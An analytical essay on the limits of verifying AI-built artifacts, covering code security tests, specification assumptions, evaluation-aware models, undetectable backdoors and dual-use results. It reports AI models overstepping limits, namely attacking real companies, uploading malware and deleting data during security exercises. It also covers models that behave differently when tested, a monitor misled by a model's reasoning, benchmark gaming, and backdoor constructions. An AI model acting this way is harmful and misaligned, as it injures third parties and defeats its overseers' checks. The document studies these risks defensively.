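The natural fix is to add a test for the missing property. A tester can restart the database after each batch of writes and check that the data is still there, and the version that doesn't store data permanently will fail. For the Berkeley store, Liu and colleagues recommend using values that the program cannot reconstruct and adding tests, such as restarts, that force it to keep real data.

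Their system also includes an auditor, an AI agent that periodically reads the code, looks for shortcuts, and writes tests to block them. On data from a Meta cache, one candidate used each key directly as a position in a table, which worked only because the keys happened to be consecutive whole numbers. The auditor added a test with scrambled keys. The replacement program handled them properly but was 17% slower, so the first candidate had gained its extra speed by giving up a quality that the earlier score did not include. Auditing accounted for about 1% of the run's $79 cost.

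Stating a requirement in words can also help. When Li and colleagues added a paragraph about random capitals to the DNS specification, the corresponding attack succeeded against 13 of 38 new programs, down from 42 of 42. The success rate of another attack, used as a control, stayed at 24%. Of these two checks, the addition therefore improved only the one it named. Even with the addition, two models still failed every time.

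In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), Liang, Gan and colleagues took 31 Python tasks from three collections and split the security tests for each into a visible set and a hidden set. The hidden set used different forms of attack, such as another way of encoding a malicious address. Four Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the programs, with five attempts per task in each condition.

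Showing the models the visible tests in advance raised the share of programs that passed all the hidden tests, for both function and security, by an average of 19.3 percentage points. With Qwen3-32B on one collection, the share rose from 22.2% to 73.3%. But results got worse in two of the nine combinations of model and collection. The smallest Qwen model wrote more working programs on one collection after being shown the tests, but the share of secure ones fell from 74.5% to 56.4%.

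The visible tests also became a less reliable check once the models had seen them. When the models had not seen them, 213 of 465 programs passed the visible tests, and 12 of those (5.6%) failed a hidden test. When the models had seen them, 389 passed, and 73 of those (18.8%) failed a hidden test. The models produced more programs that passed every test, 316 compared with 201, but also six times as many that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. A buyer who sees only the visible results would accept both kinds.

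Liang and colleagues also ran the tests after each program was written and returned the failures to the model for up to two revisions. On the same 465 programs, feedback that put security failures first repaired 80 programs and spoiled none that had already succeeded, but it broke the function of eight that had worked but were insecure. Returning the full error messages repaired 83 programs and spoiled three. Either method needed only about 0.8 extra model calls per program.

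With only 31 tasks, no difference between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models were also weaker than the best ones available, and the researchers had switched off extended reasoning where they could. Repairs can do more damage in other settings. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) used models' confidence in their own code to decide which programs to repair. The repairs removed few vulnerabilities and often broke working features, though the three models tested included older ones such as GPT-4o-mini.

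Feedback also stops once the visible tests pass. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the tests for one collection in advance, and all 55 of its programs passed them. The model therefore got no failure reports and made no revisions, although about 18% of the programs failed the hidden tests. More rounds of repair would not have helped until somebody wrote a test for an attack that the visible tests did not cover.

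## Behaviour after acceptance: new inputs and new surroundings

A verifier checks an artifact before release, but the artifact's later behaviour also depends on the conditions in which people use it. That behaviour can change because an assumption about its surroundings is false, because the tests did not establish what it would do in new conditions, or because it detects when it is being tested and acts differently then.

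### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how a specification relates to what a customer wants. A requirement R is a condition on the world, such as "the lift stops level with the floor". A specification S mentions only what happens at the boundary between the machine and the world, such as sensor signals and commands to the motor. The environment assumptions W connect the two. Using E where other accounts use W, Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the relation

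W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from W and S together, with no further knowledge of the world. The customer cares only about R, and Zave accordingly writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

In Jackson's lift, a sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and S requires the controller to turn the motor off at that moment. W includes the fact that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a worn brake lets it rise 12 inches instead, it halts 3.75 inches above the floor, and passengers may trip. The controller still satisfies S, and a proof that it does is still valid.

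W has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is in use. Jackson points out that a new system can change traffic patterns or people's habits in ways that are hard to predict, so releasing an artifact can itself make an assumption false.

### The Warsaw landing

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Two of the 70 people on board died, one of the pilots and a passenger. The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

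The aircraft had three ways to slow down. The spoilers, panels on the wings that rise to reduce lift, extended only if both main landing gear legs carried at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, deployed only if both legs carried that weight. The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed.

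Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind. According to the notes in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, pilots often approach faster in such conditions to have speed in reserve. The Lufthansa pilots added 20 knots, and a tailwind of about 18 knots, well over the limit of 10, increased their speed over the ground. They also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, but the left leg did not carry enough weight for the computer to register a landing until nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The spoilers and reversers then started working, followed about four seconds later by the wheel brakes. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 m further on.

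For the reversers, the scheme looks like this:

- R: if the pilots select reverse thrust, the reversers deploy on the runway and never in the air.
- S: the reversers deploy exactly when the pilots have selected them and both legs carry enough weight.
- W: both legs carry enough weight exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.

The reversers did what S required, but W was false for nine seconds. The delay mattered because, if the aircraft had braked fully from the first touchdown at the average deceleration given in the official report, 2.1 m/s², it would have needed about 1,820 m of the 2,030 m available. This estimate is rough, since braking would have been weaker with so little weight on the wheels.

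Textbooks often blame a different assumption. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes that the accident "might have resulted" from assuming that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. This fails in aquaplaning, when tyres slide on a layer of water. The commission did find aquaplaning, probably from the start of the landing, with up to several millimetres of water on the runway and considerable wear on three of the four main tyres. That could explain why wheel speed did not release the spoilers earlier and why the wheel brakes worked late. But the reversers had no wheel-speed condition, so aquaplaning cannot explain their delay. (The official report is inconsistent about the wheel brakes. One passage gives 72 knots as their threshold, and another says that this condition did not apply to them.)

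The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. The pilots could have abandoned the landing, but once they had decided to brake, they could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override. An override could also be dangerous, because a reverser that deploys in the air can destroy an aircraft, as happened to a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991.

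### Security tests that reached the internet

In 2026, several of Anthropic's security exercises turned into real attacks. The company had given its Claude models capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text. The exercises were safe only on the assumption that nothing the models did could reach an outside computer. Anthropic told the models in the prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

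Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on July 30, and the company's September assessment added a fourth. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica.

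In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real network made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same outputs one at a time, without the preceding context, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

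Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

The open connection explains how the models could reach real computers, but not why they kept attacking despite the evidence. Another incident supports this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it internet access.

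Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even when every assumption behind a test is true, the test can also fail to show how a model will behave in new conditions. Developers usually test a trained model on examples drawn at random from the same source as its training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on such a test. The model the developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that training starts from.

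Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair and only about 4.5% with the second.

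To see whether this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger model, varying only the final stage of training. They tested all of them on images at the strongest level of distortion and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

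| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The drop in average accuracy shows that the distorted images are harder. The larger spread shows underspecification, because copies that were nearly equal in accuracy on standard images differed more on distorted ones. A copy's standard score was also a poor predictor of how well it would handle distortion.

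The same thing happened with a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions did about equally well on the standard test, but their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. That part of the test had only 287 images, but chance would not easily explain the difference. In a language task, models that rated the similarity of sentences about equally well differed greatly in how strongly they associated occupations with gender.

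These models are old, and later results are mixed. In 2021, Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers and found that those with higher standard scores usually did better on new kinds of images too. Teney and colleagues later found datasets where classifiers with higher standard scores did worse on new kinds of images. Miller and colleagues' result is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' findings, because a standard score can distinguish a good classifier from a poor one and still give no basis for choosing between two with the same score. A buyer who needs a model to work with a particular camera therefore has to test it with that camera.

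### Cars that detected the test

More testing does not help if the artifact detects the test and behaves differently during it. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that did this. The official emissions test runs a car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The software detected the test from the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and then turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to 10 to 40 times the permitted level.

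The agency's notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. In 2017, the company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions during it, so repeating the test would not have revealed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring exhaust gases on ordinary roads, where one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides. American law already prohibited such software, so the specification covered it, but the test could not check for it.

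### Models that recognise evaluations

An AI model can behave differently in tests without anybody programming it to. In 2025, several groups reported that leading language models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, and that some behaved better when their reasoning mentioned a test. A good result in a test that the model can recognise is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

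The 2026 incidents suggest that recognising a test may also make some models' behaviour look worse than it would be in use. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models in it. Mythos 5 had been willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the experiment does not measure how often they would do the same on a real network.

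Asking the model is not conclusive either. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that its actions might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

### Backdoors that no efficient check can find

In the worst case, somebody trains the model to have a backdoor, which, like a hidden circuit in a chip, makes it misbehave in response to a trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can hide such a backdoor from every efficient test.

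Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. Let f be the honest model and g the one with a backdoor. The contractor keeps a secret key of length n that makes it possible to alter any application slightly and reverse g's decision. The theorem states that for every efficient test T that can submit applications and see the decisions, and for every polynomial p,

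|Pr[T accepts f] − Pr[T accepts g]| < 1/p(n)

once n is large enough. "Efficient" means that T's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In simplified form, g checks whether the least significant digits of an application contain a valid signature of the rest. If they do, g reverses f's decision; otherwise it gives the same decision. A tester without the key could tell the two models apart only by submitting an application with a forged signature. The theorem assumes that signatures are unforgeable, as much of internet security does. Seeing one altered application does not help anyone without the key alter another.

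This affects any efficient verifier that works by trying inputs. If it certifies that small changes to an application do not affect f's decisions, it will almost always certify the same about g, even though the contractor can reverse any of g's decisions.

Someone who reads g's code might notice the signature check. For one family of models, however, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even full access to the weights and training data does not reveal the backdoor. These models start with a layer of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The contractor uses the prescribed training method and data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. The proof assumes that a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is hard to solve, and it does not extend to every kind of neural network.

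Both results concern checks on the finished model. A bank that supplied the random numbers itself and verified every step of the training would not be relying on that kind of check. The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the training. An attacker who can only slip bad examples into the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), as its title indicates, distinguishes backdoors made this way from cryptographic ones.

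Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved in 2025 that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected. Suppose a model should multiply a number x by 7 and return the remainder after division by 101. For x = 50 the right answer is 47, but an attacker has made the model return 0. The user picks a random number, say 20, and runs the model on 50 + 20 = 70 and on 20. The answers are 86 and 39, and their difference is 47, the right answer for 50. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most 2%. The user can repeat the procedure with other random numbers and take the most common result.

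This works because the correct answers follow a simple rule, regardless of what the attacker did to the model. The 2025 proofs cover correct answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, or mostly a combination of a few wave-like patterns. Nobody has shown that decisions about loans or the contents of photographs have this structure.

### Checks during use

Developers can respond by continuing to check after acceptance. The most direct way is to write down the assumptions in W and have software test them while the system runs. For instance, before a security exercise, a program could try to contact an outside server and cancel the exercise if the connection succeeded.

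Van Lamsweerde describes finding the assumptions that need such checks by supposing that each one is false and looking for circumstances that would make it so. In one example, a car releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. But switching on the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so the handbrake could release when the driver does not intend to move. The designer can then exclude that case or have the driver press a button to release the handbrake instead.

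However, the check has to measure the right thing. Jackson mentions a control panel light that contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because it tracked the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve rather than the position of the valve itself.

A staged release limits the harm from failures that nobody anticipated. The developer releases the artifact to a few users and expands access if nothing goes wrong. If each use independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a failure, a first stage of 1,000 uses has about a 10% chance of revealing it, while 100,000 uses will almost certainly do so. This calculation assumes the early users resemble the later ones. A staged release offers no protection against an attacker who waits for the full release before using a backdoor.

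Monitoring can catch some of the rest. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled it too. Monitoring can also be slow. Anthropic identified the January incident only in August, because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

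A warning helps only if someone acts on it in time. During the approach to Warsaw, the cockpit display showed a tailwind above the permitted limit, and the pilots landed anyway.

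## Correct results with harmful uses

An artifact can keep meeting its specification after release and still do harm because of what people use it for. A result is called dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Governments first used the term for goods with civilian and military uses, and biologists and AI developers later adopted it for research.

The expected harm from a result depends on the result, who has it, and their circumstances. A verifier that examines only the result gives the same verdict whoever has it and whatever their circumstances. If the result does serious harm in one set of circumstances and none in another, that verdict must be wrong about harm in one of them. A better prover or a longer test would not help, because neither examines who has the result or their circumstances.

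### One theorem in two worlds

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Its public key contains an exponent and the product of two secret primes. A toy key might use the exponent 17 and the product 3,233, which is 61 × 53. Anyone can encrypt a message with these two numbers. Decrypting it requires another exponent, d, such that 17 × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 60 × 52. Someone who knows the primes can quickly work out that d is 2,753. Real keys commonly use 617-digit products, which no published method can factor in a practical time on an ordinary computer. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) warned in September that public-key encryption rests on shaky assumptions like this and that AI might break them.

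Suppose an AI model discovers a fast factoring method and proves in Lean that it always returns the right primes within a stated number of steps. If banks and websites rely on RSA, anyone with the method can read intercepted messages and forge signatures. If everyone has replaced RSA, and no message ever encrypted with it is still sensitive, the theorem is an advance in number theory that threatens nobody. Lean accepts the proof in both cases because the proof is the same.

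Replacing RSA would not immediately make the theorem harmless. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) writes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. It adds that some devices have encryption built in so deeply that owners may have to replace the hardware.

Something like this pair of worlds occurred in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both. Later that year the company found weaknesses in encryption that people do use, and kept the details secret. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the July results were well timed because the world was still choosing its new encryption methods. An attack that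 helps people reject a candidate scheme might expose their bank accounts if it were found ten years later, after the scheme had been adopted.

### Artifacts that are harmful in almost any hands

Some artifacts seem too dangerous for this analysis to matter. A complete design for a highly contagious and lethal virus would be harmful in almost any hands, and a specialist could recognise the danger without asking who wanted it. The argument for withholding it doesn't require most people to be malicious. If one person in a million would use such a design, and using it would kill a million people, each additional recipient adds one expected death, which few legitimate uses could justify.

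This is a good argument for screening artifacts, and it is compatible with treating dual use as a relation. H may be so large for some combinations of people and circumstances that its average is unacceptable regardless of the rest. A rule based only on the artifact can then work well, but its success depends on facts about the world, which can change. For example, countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination by about 1980, after eradicating the disease, so most people born since have no immunity. The virus would be more dangerous now than in 1960, even with an identical genome.

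The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both approaches. It counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. It also lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use, but a country may still keep up to one tonne of these in total for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. An inspector who finds a listed chemical therefore still has to ask who has it, how much they have and why.

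### A drug-design score with one term reversed

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) showed how little may separate a beneficial search from a harmful one. Some of them worked at a small American company whose software designs possible medicines. One program proposes molecules, and others predict how strongly each would act on a chosen target in the body and how toxic it would be. Each molecule's score rewards activity and penalises toxicity. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers had the software reward toxicity instead of penalising it.

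In simplified form, they replaced

score = activity − toxicity

with

score = activity + toxicity

Suppose two molecules both have an activity of 0.9, but one has a toxicity of 0.1 and the other 0.9. The safer molecule ranks higher under the original score, by 0.8 to 0, but the more toxic one ranks higher under the changed score, by 1.8 to 1.0.

In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The generator and the predictors worked as before, and only the goal had changed. A check of whether the software returned molecules that scored well would have passed both runs.

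The experiment shows that a designer cannot always make such a system safe by removing its ability to predict toxicity. Drug developers need those predictions to avoid poisoning patients, and without them the original score would no longer penalise dangerous molecules. The experiment does not show that the company had designed 40,000 weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules, and they expected some of the predictions to be wrong. Anyone who wanted to use one of the molecules would have to make it, which takes skill and government-controlled materials.

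### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order already screen for misuse. Their software compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and a person reviews the matches. This works well for copies of known genes, but AI tools can now redesign a protein to have a very different sequence but roughly the same shape, and perhaps the same function.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested the screens in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). The team, led by researchers at Microsoft, used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern on a computer, producing more than 70,000 versions. They then submitted the corresponding DNA sequences to four screening programs, one of which flagged only 23% of them.

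The researchers worked with the screening companies on a fix before publishing. After the fix, the programs flagged 72% of the redesigned sequences on average, and 97% of those most likely to work according to computer predictions. The 23% came from one program and the 72% is an average, so the difference between them does not measure how much the fix helped. The 97% is more relevant, because missing a toxin that does not work does no harm. But it depends on the accuracy of the predictions, since the team did not make the proteins. It also covers only variants from the tools available at the time, and a newer tool might produce others that the updated programs miss.

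The old screens checked for similarity to a listed sequence, which was a good sign of danger as long as dangerous sequences came from nature. Redesigned sequences can be dangerous without that similarity, much as programs that return stored seeds instead of stored data can pass a benchmark without being working databases.

The team's own results could help a screening company find its weak points or help somebody evade its screening. So the team published the main findings but gave control of the sensitive data and methods to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation that checks who is asking and why before granting access.

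### Weaknesses in encryption that people still use

In late 2026, AI companies faced this decision about the encryption that protects much of the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They believed they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so.

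The NSA publicly advised a faster move to post-quantum cryptography on December 2. These methods are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could factor large numbers quickly. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the new US post-quantum standards, and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

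The statement does not name the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who, after a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. His advice is about what to replace and does not confirm where the weaknesses are.

Accounts of the government's response differ. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who say that all three companies have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei agrees that the government asked but writes that it is unclear whether every company complied, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. Reuters' sources also say the NSA is considering rules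 that might require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work and might give the agency the first look at significant code-breaking results. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role and said that "who sees what when" was for it to decide. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also worry that China could steal the companies' work. A verified attack is particularly easy for a thief to use. Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack is extremely easy to check, because anybody who is sent the code can confirm that it recovers keys. But whoever receives the code also has the attack. A company could instead show that it can factor large numbers, without revealing its method, by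 factoring one that somebody else has chosen.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who also worked on the undetectable backdoors, gives two main reasons. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived serious attempts to break it, so fewer attempts mean less reason for trust. And nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The security expert Christopher Soghoian similarly told Reuters that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as *Fortune* discloses.

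Keeping a known weakness secret denies it to people who could not find it themselves. Pausing research also prevents new discoveries that a spy could steal, but the companies then learn less about which systems most urgently need replacing. Both measures become less useful once rivals can do the same work. One of Reuters' sources cites estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that applied to cryptography, a rival could repeat a December discovery by March. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier, and many organisations will probably take longer. On these figures, Goldwasser is right that restricting research cannot be the main defence. Withholding the details for a few months is still worthwhile because it gives defenders time and keeps the attack from people who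 could use it but not discover it.

### One model for two groups of users

AI developers also make release decisions that depend on the user. On November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Mythos lacks those safeguards (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026). Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes.

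A test of the underlying model's capabilities gives the same result for both products, so it cannot by itself determine who should have which. Anthropic has to decide who may use the version without safeguards, and nothing in the software determines that decision. This is true even if the model and its safeguards are counted together as one artifact, which would make the two products different artifacts.

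A hospital's security team might ask for a working attack on its own patient database to check that a repair was effective. A criminal could send exactly the same request. A safeguard based only on the request has to allow both or refuse both, while a programme that has checked the hospital's identity can distinguish between them. Even work meant to make software safer can produce results that attackers could use. Claude found hundreds of bugs while proving that open-source libraries do not crash.

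OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Restricting access works best when the developer keeps control of the artifact. Anthropic can close an account if a customer misuses Mythos, but nobody can withdraw a published theorem or a model whose weights people have downloaded. Requiring people to apply for access can also exclude independent researchers who have good intentions but no organisation to vouch for them.

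### Adding a misuse screen to the verifier

A developer could add a clause to the specification that rejects dangerous artifacts. Because a verifier can check only properties of the artifact, the clause has to name a property such as "resembles a listed toxin" or "has a predicted toxicity above 0.5". These properties are useful signs of danger, but they are not the same as misuse. For example, a laboratory developing a vaccine may order a gene from a virus the screen is designed to detect, and the screen would then correctly identify the sequence in a harmless order.

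Even an accurate screen would raise far more false alarms than real ones, because malicious orders are rare. If 10 of a million DNA orders are malicious, and the screen flags 97% of those and 1% of the rest, it raises about 10,010 alarms, of which about one in a thousand is real. Checking the customers adds information that is not in the DNA. If that check clears 99% of the flagged harmless orders and none of the malicious ones, about 110 alarms remain, of which about one in eleven is real. That is few enough to investigate each one thoroughly.

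A stricter screen misses fewer malicious orders but raises more false alarms. If it flagged 99% of malicious orders and 5% of the others, then in every million orders it would catch an average of 0.2 more malicious ones and raise about 40,000 more false alarms. Whether that is worth it depends on how much damage one missed order could do, which is again a fact about the world.

In mathematics, even a useful sign of danger is hard to specify. A clause could reject any theorem that gives a fast factoring method, but it would also have to cover every other problem that encryption relies on. Someone would have to list the encryption methods in use and update the list as organisations replaced old systems. A strict screen might also have blocked the July attack on HAWK, which revealed a weakness in the scheme before people adopted it.

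The screen can be dangerous too, because a program that accurately recognises toxic molecules can also be used to search for them, as Urbina and colleagues did. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in encryption while testing their models' capabilities before release. The screening companies that Wittmann and colleagues worked with had to know which sequences evaded their software before they could repair it, and that knowledge would have been just as useful to an attacker.

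A verifier could take the user and the circumstances as inputs as well as the artifact. It would then be more like a licensing office, and its answers would be only as good as its information about people. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, though the case never went to trial because the suspect had died. If the FBI was right, a check of the user would have approved the sender, an experienced anthrax researcher with a legitimate reason to have the bacteria.

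## Where specifiable domains end

A misuse screen is hard to specify because harm depends on people and circumstances outside the artifact. Other properties resist specification for different reasons. "Easy to use" has no agreed definition, while "safe to swallow" has a fairly clear meaning but no formula that predicts it from a molecule's structure. A verifier can certify a property only as far as four conditions hold:

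- Somebody can express the property as a definite test.
- The people who rely on the certificate agree that the test captures what they care about.
- Somebody can model the relevant surroundings, such as the hardware, the user or the human body.
- Somebody can afford to run the check.

### Seven examples

The grades below are rough judgements. They apply to the property in each row, not to everything about the artifact.

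| Artifact and property | Expressible | Agreed meaning | Surroundings modelled | Affordable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression program: restores the original data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theorem: follows from the axioms | Yes | Nearly always | None needed | Yes, given a formal proof |
| Compiler: preserves what programs do | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Increasingly |
| User interface: easy to use | Partly | Partly | Poorly | Partly |
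| Medicine: safe for patients | Partly | Partly | Poorly | For common harms |
| Legal brief: sound and persuasive | Partly | Partly | Poorly | For citations |
| Public policy: leaves people better off | Poorly | No | Poorly | Rarely |

Lossless compression meets all four conditions, as lean-zip's theorem shows, but a small change to the property, from "is the same" to "looks the same", makes it fit them less well. JPEG, the common format for photographs, shrinks files by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to notice. Whether a picture looks the same depends on the viewer and the screen, so engineers measure differences between pixels, which only roughly match what people see.

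Proving a theorem doesn't require a model of its surroundings. The main thing left to dispute is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. They didn't match in the translation that turned x into a natural number.

Compilers come close to the same standard. The C language deliberately gives no meaning to some faulty programs, such as those that read past the end of an array, and programmers still argue about what a compiler may do with them. CompCert's proof covers only programs that have a defined meaning, and assumes a model of the processor. Even so, *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* notes that CompCert was vastly more reliable than GCC and Clang in testing, even though it ran on unverified operating systems and processors.

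Only parts of a user interface are easy to specify. Web accessibility guidelines set a minimum contrast of 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background, which software can check instantly. A page can meet that rule and still put the cancel button where users are unlikely to look. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. No mathematical formula describes a good seat, so designers rely on general guidelines, users' demands and taste.

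Clinical trials test medicines, but they need many more patients to detect rarer harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 5% chance of seeing no case at all (0.999^3,000). For a harm that affects one patient in 100,000, a trial would need 300,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting it. Regulators therefore approve medicines based on smaller trials and keep collecting reports of side effects afterwards.

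A program can confirm that every case cited in a legal brief exists and that the quotations are accurate, but competent lawyers disagree about whether those cases support the argument. Public policy is even harder to verify. A city that charges drivers to enter its centre can measure whether traffic falls by 10%, but it can't rerun the year without the charge to see whether the charge caused the fall. A resident who breathes cleaner air and a plumber who pays to reach customers may also judge the same result differently.

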